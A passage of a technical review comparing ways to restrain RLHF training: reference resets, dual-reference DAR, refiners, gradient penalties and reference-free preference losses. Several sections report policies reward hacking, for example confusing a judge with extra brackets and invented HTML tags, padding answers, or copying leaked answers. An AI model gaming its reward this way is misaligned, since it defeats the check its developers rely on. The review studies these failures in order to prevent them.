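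Weakening the penalty did not work as well as resetting the reference. With the smaller Pythia model, no fixed β gave as good a trade-off between gold score and divergence from the starting model as resets did. In theory, five full stages of training with resets at β = 0.3 should be equivalent to training with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. After 1,200 updates, the two policies had similar proxy scores, roughly as predicted, but the one trained with resets had a much higher gold score. Keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/2, β/3 and so on at the points where resets would have happened worked better than a constant β but worse than resets.

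The β/k result describes only the optimum, and two runs can reach the same proxy score with different policies. Ackermann and colleagues therefore examined training within a stage. Just after a reset, the proxy reward rises quickly and the gradients grow. Once the reward has levelled off, the gradients shrink, and the policy settles in a region where small random changes to its weights reduce the reward only slightly. The proxy also predicted the gold model's preferences better in that region. On this explanation, each stage leaves the policy where the reward is more reliable, and the next stage starts from there. Longer stages gave better results, which fits this explanation, although stages of 400 updates took too much compute for regular use. The same reasoning led the researchers to penalise large gradients directly.

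The estimator could also explain part of the difference. Their software computed the penalty in the loss, where GRPO usually uses k3. The β/k result does not hold for k3, because training with it leads to the optimum for the swapped KL divergence. With the swapped penalty in the three-answer example, the policy gives the long answer 88% of the time after two stages at β = 1, but 81% after one stage at β = 0.5. Also, k3's gradient is accurate only while the policy is close to the reference, and resets keep the policy close. Repeating the comparison with k1 in the reward would show how much of the advantage remains when the gradient is correct.

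Resets did less well in a second experiment, on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the pairs and judged the results. Resets reached win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for Qwen models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference. The researchers then repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with two more reward models. Across the three runs at that size, resets beat the fixed reference only with the most accurate reward model, by 42.4% to 38.5%. This is discouraging because a safeguard should help most when the reward is poor. But these runs stopped as soon as the win rate in training peaked, so they may have included few resets.

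### Penalising distance from both models

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the starting model in the penalty but combine it with the current policy. They argue that PPO's two safeguards come into conflict. The reference penalty favours policies near the starting model, π₀, while clipping favours policies near the current one, π_t. As π_t moves away from π₀, fewer policies are close to both, so training may miss better policies that small, stable updates could have reached.

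A policy can move any distance from the reference if the extra reward is large enough, so the argument is wrong to treat the reference penalty as a boundary. Clipping also leaves the optimum of the penalised objective unchanged and mainly slows the policy's approach to it. The fixed reference is what limits the final policy, and the method changes that reference.

Their objective is

E[A(y)] − β · [α · KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t)],

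where A is the response's advantage, β sets the total strength of the penalty and α is the share that goes to the starting model. The two divergences combine into one. For each response, the bracket averages

α log(π/π₀) + (1 − α) log(π/π_t) = log π − log(π₀^α · π_t^(1−α)).

Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence from a single reference proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), a geometric mix of the two models. As the policy changes, this reference moves part of the way with it.

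Repeating the earlier calculation shows how far this can go. If training fully solves the objective in each round, then after t rounds the policy is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(s · r(y)/β), with s = [1 − (1 − α)^t]/α.

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary reference penalty, with s always equal to 1. Setting α = 0 gives a full reset in every round, with s equal to t. For values in between, s rises towards 1/α instead of growing without limit as it does under full resets. The policy therefore approaches the one that a fixed penalty of strength αβ would produce, which is β/10 when α = 0.1.

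He and colleagues first added the second penalty to PPO, with and without clipping, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to give helpful answers.

| | Average reward | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Dual-PPO | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Dual-PPO with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, appears to be the same model that supplied the reward during training. If the policies learned to exploit its mistakes, that would also raise their win rates. The Dual-PPO runs also used three times PPO's learning rate and one pass over each batch instead of four. Their long-run pull towards the starting model was weaker, with αβ at 0.006 and 0.009 compared with 0.03 for PPO. But the search for PPO's best β included 0.01, so a weaker penalty alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

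### Turning the objective into weighted fine-tuning

Their main method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), replaces PPO with a form of supervised fine-tuning. The optimum in each round is proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(A/β). Dividing this by π_t shows, up to a constant, how much more often the optimum would give a response than the current policy does. DAR samples responses from the current policy and uses this ratio as the weight of each one in an ordinary fine-tuning loss:

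weight = min[(π₀(y)/π_t(y))^α · exp(A(y)/β), 20].

The first factor discounts responses that have become more common since the start of training. If a response is now 100 times as likely as under the starting model and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.01^0.1, or about 0.63. If it is a million times as likely, the factor is still 0.25. The second factor grows with the advantage, which DAR computes by subtracting the average reward of four responses to the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation across the batch. Every weight is positive, so DAR never directly lowers the probability of a poor response, which becomes rarer only because others become more common.

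The cap of 20 prevents the exponential from producing enormous weights. He and colleagues do not report how often it takes effect, but we can estimate this from their settings. Ignoring the first factor, a response reaches the cap when its advantage is β · log 20, or about 3β. In the main experiments β was 0.05, so a response reached the cap with an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. If advantages were roughly normally distributed, about 44% of responses would be at the cap, and another 44% would have weights below 0.05. At that setting, DAR is close to fine-tuning equally on the better responses and ignoring the rest. In a later experiment with β = 0.5, the threshold was 1.5 standard deviations, which only about 7% of responses would reach.

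The cap also weakens the pull towards the starting model. With β = 0.05, a response that has become 100 times as likely reaches the cap at an advantage of 0.17 standard deviations, barely above the usual 0.15. The pull matters more when small changes add up over many tokens. If each token of a 256-token response has become about 1.2 times as likely, the threshold rises to 0.40.

He and colleagues tested DAR on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, measuring its win rate against the starting model. In the first setup, they trained Qwen2-7B with rewards from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. In the second, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5.1 was the judge.

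| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean | Mean in second setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.87% | 80.61% | 82.94% | 78.80% | 64.98% |
| RLOO | 77.59% | 87.98% | 85.00% | 83.52% | 76.65% |
| GRPO | 83.03% | 86.93% | 85.50% | 85.15% | 75.21% |
| DAR | 98.27% | 93.16% | 85.84% | 92.42% | 82.60% |

Most of DAR's lead over GRPO comes from summaries, where it is 15 points ahead. On harmlessness, the difference is about the size of the variation between random seeds. The figures for the first setup come from each method's best checkpoint. DAR also came first in the second setup, which is useful evidence because the model, reward and judge were all different. However, the second setup tested new responses, so it does not provide an independent judgment of the original ones.

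Much of DAR's lead seems to come from the switch to weighted fine-tuning rather than from the mixed reference alone. When the researchers optimised the same two-part objective with ordinary policy gradients, the reward collapsed, and Dual-PPO's results varied widely between seeds. The margins were smaller in a more conventional test with a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. DAR's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model in that test was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO and 50.5% for GRPO.

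Varying α tests the reference's effect more directly. With β fixed at 0.05, lowering α improved performance but made responses longer. At α = 0, which puts no weight on the starting model, the policy began to exploit the reward. Its responses became needlessly long, and 8% never ended. According to the calculation above, how far the policy can move is unlimited at α = 0 but limited even at α = 0.1.

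### Correcting responses instead of measuring distance

Ma and colleagues, whose coding and dialogue models collapsed without a penalty, use the starting model as an "online refiner" that corrects the policy's responses during training. The starting model receives the question and the policy's response, with instructions to copy the response if it is good and otherwise to make the smallest correction that fixes it. If the corrected version earns a higher reward than the original, training adds a supervised loss that makes the correction more likely. Otherwise, the program discards the correction.

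In one coding problem, the policy's program ran but failed its tests because of an indexing error, earning a reward of −0.3. The refiner fixed the condition that caused the error, which raised the reward to 1. The refiner's weights stay fixed, but its corrections change with the policy because they start from what the policy wrote. A good response incurs almost no penalty, even when it is far from anything the starting model would write on its own.

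With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward kept rising with the refiner as the policy moved away from the starting model, but levelled off early with a fixed KL penalty. The learning rate favoured this result. Ma and colleagues raised it until training with the fixed reference began to collapse, to study policies that had moved far from the starting model. However, they then tuned the strength of the KL penalty and reused the other settings for the refiner without further tuning.

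They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model using DAPO, with and without the refiner. Its average score on four Python benchmarks rose from 25.2% before training to 29.3% with DAPO alone and 33.0% with the refiner added. The refiner improved on DAPO's score by about 13%. The paper reports this improvement as 30.8%, but that is the gain over the untrained model. Training took 26.3 hours with the refiner and 17.8 hours without it.

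Besides restraining the policy, the refiner has access to the reward for coding problems, and its successful corrections provide new training examples that solve problems the policy got wrong. Some of the gain may come from these examples. Giving DAPO the same corrected solutions as extra data would help separate their effect from that of the restraint.

The method is also better suited to broken outputs than to reward hacking, because it keeps a correction only when the reward model scores it higher. If a reward model scores long answers too highly and the policy has learned to pad its responses, a refiner that removed the padding would lower the score, and the method would discard the correction. This is harmless when the reward comes from thorough tests of a program, but in the dialogue experiment the reward came from a learned model, and that model's score was also the measure of success.

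### When the reference drifts

A moving reference can make a policy look closer to the starting model than it is. After two stages at β = 1 in the three-answer example, the policy's divergence from its latest reference is 0.67, but its divergence from the starting model is 2.21. A training chart that shows only the first number would leave out most of the change. Researchers can measure the second number during training by keeping the original model loaded, which takes extra memory, or measure it later from saved checkpoints.

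Resets can also make a mistake harder to correct. Suppose the long answer's score is wrong, and the program resets the reference to the second-stage policy, which gives that answer 59% of the time. Returning to the starting model's behaviour would now incur a penalty of 1.29 points. If someone then corrected the reward, this penalty would slow the policy's recovery, whereas a penalty based on the original reference would have sped it up.

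Penalizing divergence from the original model also preserves abilities that the reward does not measure. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, models that diverged further from the original forgot more, and a penalty based on a recent reference does not limit that divergence. The runaway responses in NVIDIA's third run were a failure of this general kind, although nothing in the report shows that the resets caused them. If the program had copied that policy into the reference, the penalty would no longer have discouraged endless repetition.

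Much therefore depends on which version of the policy becomes the reference. NVIDIA could detect a bad version by testing its model on held-out problems with known answers. Runs that use a learned reward often lack such a check, because a version may score well by exploiting that reward. Separate human evaluations before each reset would help, but they are slow and expensive.

DAR gives the starting model a permanent share of the penalty, so it doesn't rely entirely on these checks. The share limits how far the policy can move, but that helps only if the limit takes effect before the policy starts to exploit the reward. In the three-answer example, β = 1 and α = 0.1 lead to the same optimum as a fixed penalty of 0.1, where the policy gives the long answer almost every time. If that answer's score is wrong, the starting model's share is too small to help.

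## Penalising the gradient instead of the distance

Reference penalties, whether fixed or moving, measure how far the policy is from another model. Ackermann and colleagues propose to ignore that distance and steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy's weights barely change its reward. They expect the reward to be more accurate there. Their runs with reference resets seemed to reach such regions as a side effect, so they then aimed for flatness directly, with the objective

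J(θ) − γ · ‖∇J(θ)‖².

Here θ is the policy's weights, J(θ) is its average reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The length of the gradient, ‖∇J(θ)‖, measures how steeply the reward rises. The formula contains no reference model, so the policy can move any distance as long as the gradient stays small.

### Why the reward might be more accurate in flat regions

The argument begins with the claim that the penalty leads training to flat maxima. Suppose one path gains a point of reward over 1 unit of change in the weights, and another gains it over 0.1 units. The slopes are 1 and 10. The penalty is γ times the squared slope, so at γ = 0.01 it is 0.01 on the first path and 1 on the second, where it is as large as the whole gain. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, however sharp, so the penalty can only steer training away from sharp peaks by discouraging the steep climb towards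 them.

Ackermann and colleagues extend the argument from weights to responses by assuming a Gaussian policy, a kind often used for robots, which chooses a preferred action and adds normally distributed noise of a fixed size. Changing the weights shifts the preferred action, so if small changes to the weights reduce the reward only slightly, small shifts in the action do too. If the slope of the training reward also changes gradually, the policy will rarely sample two nearly identical actions with very different rewards.

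The last step assumes that the true reward is smooth, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between responses. Two responses within a distance δ then differ by at most Lδ in true reward. If the reward model puts them more than K apart, and K is larger than Lδ, it must be wrong about them. Its average loss on the policy's responses exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P,

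where P is the share of sampled pairs with this problem. For example, a true difference of at most 1 means that people prefer the better response at most 73% of the time, but a reward model that puts the two more than 3 points apart predicts over 95%. If a fifth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.02.

This shows that sharp differences in reward between similar responses imply errors, but a reward model without such differences can also be wrong. The assumptions also fit language models poorly, because language models choose from separate tokens instead of adding noise to a number, and there is no obvious distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps using the model's internal representations. But in mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward may not be smooth under any natural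 distance.

The better support is experimental. The researchers labelled summaries with a gold reward model and measured how well the training reward model predicted the gold model's preferences as a 0.5-billion-parameter policy changed. With a strong gradient penalty, the training reward model's loss fell below its value at the start of training. They did not see this with a KL penalty or with resets.

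### Computing the penalty

To follow the new objective exactly, the optimiser would need to know how the slope along each weight changes as every other weight changes. For a model with 3 billion weights, the full table of these numbers would have about 9 × 10¹⁸ entries. A finite difference avoids this by comparing the gradient at two nearby points. The program computes the gradient g, moves the weights a tiny distance ε · g in the direction that lowers the reward, computes a second gradient g′ there and restores the weights. It then updates the policy in the direction

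g − (γ/ε) · (g − g′),

with a constant factor absorbed into γ. If the slope is getting steeper on the way up, g is larger than g′ and the update shrinks. If the slope is constant, the penalty has no effect. In the mathematics experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, which reduces the formula to g′. The program then simply applies the gradient from the slightly worse position. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older method from supervised learning that fixes the length of the small move.

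Strictly, the second gradient should use fresh responses from the policy with the shifted weights. Generating them would almost double the training time, so the program reuses the first batch. In a test on summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best score was 58.4% with reused responses, 54.6% with importance weights to correct for the reuse, and 53.0% with fresh responses. Ackermann and colleagues think fresh responses did worse because they add noise. But each setting was run only once, and with reused responses a threefold change in γ could shift the score by nearly ten points.

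These scores are also below those the same model reached on this task with a fixed reference (62.2%) and with resets (78.1%), so the gradient penalty did worse than both methods if the runs are comparable.

The gradient penalty made a full training step about 1% longer on eight GH200 processors. It raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

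### Results with a learned reward model

The main test with a learned reward was the experiment on general instructions in which resets had given mixed results. It used prompts from the AlpacaFarm collection. The table adds the runs with the gradient penalty and with no penalty, and shows win rates against reference responses for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
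| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every size, but its lead over the KL penalty was only 1.6 points at the two smaller sizes. The 6.4-point lead at 3 billion parameters comes from one experiment in which the researchers tried two values of β and one of γ. In the two repeat runs at the middle size, the gradient penalty beat KL by 3.2 and 1.7 points, though with the most accurate reward model it finished 2.2 points behind resets.

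All of these runs stopped when the training win rate peaked, so the table compares the policies at their best and does not show how long each method would have prevented a decline. The KL penalty was in the loss, probably using the k3 estimator, so a version with the correct gradient might have narrowed the gap.

### Mathematics with a rule or a judge

The clearest evidence on when a KL penalty helps comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, using either an exact check of the answer or a judge's score as the reward. The judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was given the correct answer and rated each response's correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems answered correctly, averaged over three runs for the 0.5B model.

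| | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points. An exact check gives policies little to exploit, and staying near a reference model that solves 3% of the problems slows learning. With the judge, the larger model reached 55.5% with the same penalty and 1.9% without it. Without a penalty, policies learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy. The KL penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy with the judge by 3.5 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

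*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that a KL penalty can lower accuracy even when the checker is flawed. The experiment trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication, small enough to calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. When every problem had a different accepted mistake, training made these mistakes rarer, because each earned no reward on the other problems, and all the problems shared weights. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 undid this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. As the formula for the optimal policy predicts, the penalty preserved the starting model's ratio of right to wrong among accepted answers, which helps only if that ratio is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

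The policy could not fool an exact check, so the gradient penalty's gain there needs another explanation. One possibility is the extra reward for formatting, which was worth up to 3 points, compared with 2 for a correct answer. The policy trained without a penalty concentrated on formatting, while the one trained with the gradient penalty formatted slightly less well but solved more problems.

The settings also somewhat favoured the gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates with the gradient penalty and with no penalty, and used the higher one only for the gradient penalty, where it helped. They did not tune β for mathematics. Their value of 0.05 was 500 times the one NVIDIA used in its long runs, so a weaker KL penalty might have hurt the smaller model less.

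Both models did worse when trained with the judge and the gradient penalty than with the exact check and no penalty. But the penalty did make a smaller judge more useful. Training the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge gave about the same accuracy as training it without the penalty and with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and took 84 minutes instead of 88.

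On MATH, a harder set of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8% with no penalty and to 57.6% with the gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues did not run a KL penalty on MATH. They grouped the problems by how well the starting model did on each category and concluded that training without a penalty comes to focus on easy questions. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of that training, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the other four groups fell. However, the second-easiest group fell the most, from 76.2% to 73.9%, and the hardest group lost only 0.9 points, which looks more like a general loss of stability than a shift towards easy questions.

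Other researchers have used flatness to preserve variety. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) added a form of SAM to GRPO and two of its variants, without a KL penalty. The trained models became more likely to solve a mathematics problem at least once in 256 attempts, while their accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same. This result supports using flatness to keep rare correct solutions, but because the rewards were exact checks, it doesn't show whether flatness protects against reward hacking.

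### Flat regions where the reward is wrong

A policy can also reach a flat region by exploiting the reward completely. In the three-answer example, suppose the policy has three adjustable numbers, one per answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its number. The gradient's length is 0.30 at the reference model's probabilities, rises to 0.67 when the policy gives the long answer 59% of the time, and falls to 0.03 at 99%. The penalty therefore discourages the shift towards the long answer but has almost no effect once the shift is complete. These values are the same whether or not the long answer's high score is a mistake.

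Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour flat but incorrect maxima, though they did not see this in their experiments. They also warn that favouring such maxima would make the gradient a misleading signal. In one of their unpenalised runs with the judge, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the reward, which suggests that monitoring the gradient could help detect exploitation. This would not work in a flat region where the reward is wrong, because the gradient would stay small.

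*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the extreme case of a checker that accepts every response. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so the penalty corrects nothing, however many responses are wrong. The paper also proves a more general limit. If a checker accepts a mix of correct and incorrect responses, its output would be the same if the correct ones were incorrect and the incorrect ones correct. A method that relies only on that output therefore makes the same update in both cases. If the update makes wrong answers rarer and correct ones no rarer in one case, it makes correct answers rarer and wrong ones no rarer in the other, so no such method can guarantee an improvement in both.

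The limit also applies to KL penalties, but these at least restrict how much can change. For a reward of 0 or 1, Moya and colleagues show that idealised training from the reference model changes the probability of accepted wrong answers by at most √((1 − p)/(2β)), where p is the starting acceptance rate. With p = 0.5, this bound is 0.5 at β = 1 and 2.2 at β = 0.05. The second value provides no restriction, because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

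Moya and colleagues point out that the theorem does not contradict the AlpacaFarm or GSM8K results. The flatness argument makes an extra assumption, that a correct reward gives similar scores to similar responses. The method should therefore work better when the reward's errors are sharp exceptions than when they are broad mistakes. For example, a judge that a few odd symbols can fool has sharp errors, while a reward model that overrates every long answer may have broad ones.

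In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) independently tested the gradient penalty and SAM on an error of the broad kind. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole that leaked the answers. After one pass through the data, the model's true reward, measured without the loophole, was 0.39 with the gradient penalty, 0.44 with SAM and 0.19 with neither. After two passes it was zero in all three cases, even though every run also had a weak KL penalty. Seeking flatness only delayed the copying of leaked answers, perhaps because copying works on every problem and small changes to the weights would probably not disrupt it.

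This preliminary study promoted a rival method and does not report the strength of the gradient penalty, so a better-tuned version might have lasted longer. The rival method first trains the model briefly on clean examples, then allows only updates in the main directions in which that training moved the weights. After two passes, the model's true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53. The clean examples contain information about correct behaviour that the flawed reward lacks, and a guarantee would need such information according to the theorem from Moya and colleagues.

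## Learning from preference pairs without a reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model but still needs a reference model. SimPO, ORPO and CPO also learn from fixed preference pairs but need neither model.

### Where the reference enters DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimum of the penalised objective, rearranged to give the reward: r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Z is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Putting the policy in place of π* turns the reward model's loss into −log σ(m), where

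m = β log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − β log(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)).

This is the DPO margin given earlier, with its terms regrouped. The second term is a constant for each pair. Each training step moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)].

The reference model affects only the factor σ(−m), so it can change the size of a pair's update but not its direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

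Here is an invented pair, with log-probabilities for whole responses:

| | Tokens | Reference model | Policy | Policy, average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −40 | −36 | −1.8 |
| Rejected | 10 | −12 | −15 | −1.5 |

At β = 0.1, the policy's own term is 0.1 × (−36 + 15) = −2.1. The reference term is 0.1 × (−40 + 12) = −2.8, and subtracting it gives a margin of 0.7. DPO therefore treats the pair as correctly ranked, even though the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response.

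Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that when the reference model strongly prefers the wrong response, the gradient fades too early, before the policy has reversed the ranking. In the example, σ(−m) would fall to 0.06 by the time the policy assigned the two responses equal probability. However, part of the reference term corrects for length, since a longer response tends to have a lower total probability.

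### Three losses without a reference

SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token, written here as a, and replaces the reference term with a fixed target margin γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β · a(chosen) − β · a(rejected) − γ).

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the example gives 2 × (−1.8 + 1.5) − 1 = −1.6. Under SimPO, the pair is wrongly ranked and has a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.33 under DPO. Meng, Xia and Chen designed the loss this way in *SimPO* (2024) because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by DPO's measure, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

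Researchers developed CPO for machine translation and described it in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). It drops the reference term from DPO and adds a supervised term on the chosen response:

CPO loss = −log σ(β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected)) − λ log π(chosen).

ORPO, from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, also has a supervised term, but compares odds. Let p be e raised to the average log-probability, and let odds = p/(1 − p). Then

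ORPO loss = −log p(chosen) − λ log σ(log(odds(chosen)/odds(rejected))).

Hong and colleagues wanted to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses alone, the rejected responses also became more likely, because both were dialogue in a similar style. They added the odds term to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

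Mathematically, these losses still have a reference. *InPars+* (2025), a paper on training search systems, describes CPO as DPO with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of SimPO from an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference. The optimal policy for this objective is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). In the earlier three-answer example at β = 1, this policy gives the long answer 84% of the time, compared with 12% under the ordinary penalty, because it does not account for the low probability that the starting model assigns to that answer. Length normalisation and the target margin are practical additions that do not follow from this derivation.

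### What restrains the policy instead

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's policies stayed reasonably close to the starting model even without a reference model. They credit a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of language models to learn new data without forgetting old knowledge. Training is also short, since one pass over UltraFeedback, a common dataset of about 61,000 pairs, takes about 480 updates at a batch size of 128. Typical learning rates are 6 to 20 times lower than in the supervised stage.

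The losses also push less on a pair as its margin grows. Once a pair exceeds SimPO's target margin by 3, its weight in the gradient falls to 0.05. Length normalisation further reduces each pair's effect on the model. For a 300-token response, β = 1 in SimPO multiplies the total log-probability by 0.0033, which is close to a well-tuned β in DPO. Without normalisation, SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one setup, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

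Meng and colleagues saw no collapse when they tuned SimPO properly, but they acknowledge that it could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

### A supervised term as a safeguard

The supervised term in CPO and ORPO adds a further restraint by keeping the chosen responses likely. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why such a term can guard against over-optimisation.

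Their example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain only one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, no matter how the rest is split between a and c. A policy that writes a half the time and c the other half therefore minimizes the loss, even though c is worthless. The reference model does not prevent this, because its probability for c never enters the loss. Adding −log π(a) to the loss does prevent it, because the best policy then always writes a.

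In the general argument, an adversary picks, for each policy, a reward function that fits the comparisons well but makes the policy look as poor as possible relative to a baseline. Training should choose the policy that does best against this adversary, so that it does not favour responses whose high scores the data do not support. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to minimising DPO's loss plus a supervised loss on the baseline's responses. They call the resulting method regularised preference optimisation (RPO) and, in practice, use the chosen responses as the baseline.

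The guarantee requires that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the family of reward functions being considered, that this family is convex or nearly so, and that the data cover both the baseline and the policy RPO is compared with. RPO's shortfall against that policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. The constant is large, though. If rewards lie between 0 and 3 and the terms for coverage and model complexity are both 1, the bound is uninformative until there are about 33,000 comparisons.

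RPO beat DPO on two chat benchmarks, and the chosen responses lost much less probability than they did under DPO. But RPO keeps DPO's reference model, so the theorem does not cover CPO or ORPO, which do not use one.

### Original results and fairer comparisons

In early experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues used ORPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for Zephyr β, a DPO-trained model of the same size. Meng and colleagues later reported that SimPO beat all of these alternatives. The table shows their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

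| | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO also ran about 20% faster than DPO and used about 10% less memory. The memory saving depends on the implementation, because DPO with fixed data can compute the reference probabilities once, before training, and then unload the reference model.

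Most of SimPO's lead disappeared in a later comparison, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), who also developed TR-DPO, ran a separate supervised stage before every method, then tried at least six values of β and, in most cases, several learning rates. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO won 91.2% of its comparisons, against 91.6% with SimPO and 90.2% with ORPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model on Arena-Hard, the scores were 19.0%, 21.5% and 20.9%, each uncertain by about two points either way. Meng and colleagues had also tuned their baselines, but results can depend on how far the search goes. In the later comparison, the best β for DPO with the 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.003.

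ORPO improved most from the new setup. It scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained in one stage from a base model, as originally designed. It scored 24.1% when supervised training was moved to a separate stage and the supervised term was removed from the loss, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Keeping the supervised term after that separate stage lowered the score to 13.4%. This term, which Liu and colleagues recommend as a safeguard, can therefore lower performance, at least at the weight used in ORPO.

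Using a reference made no consistent difference. It mattered more whether the loss compared the two responses with each other, as DPO, SimPO and ORPO do, or raised or lowered the likelihood of each one separately. The one sign that a reference helps was that DPO and IPO, a similar method that also uses one, generally did better than the rest when the supervised stage used only 1% to 5% of its data. The study did not include CPO.

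### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Losses without a reference model can also make both responses less likely, as DPO tends to, because apart from their supervised terms they depend only on the gap between the two responses. Suppose further training lowers the policy's log-probabilities in the invented pair from −36 to −44 for the chosen response and from −15 to −27 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 3,000 times less likely, but DPO's margin has risen from 0.7 to 1.1 and SimPO's from −1.6 to 0, so both losses have fallen.

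This happens often enough to have a name, likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it in DPO. The gradient shows how it can arise. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r.

This is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. If the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected one has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the result is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the chosen response loses probability. Similar responses are more likely to have similar gradients. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies trace displacement to pairs of similar responses, although they measure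 similarity in different ways.

Training on other pairs can also contribute to a drop in a chosen response's probability. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one update on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, as intended. The paper suggests that in full training, updates on one response also affect responses with related meanings, which can make a chosen response less likely.

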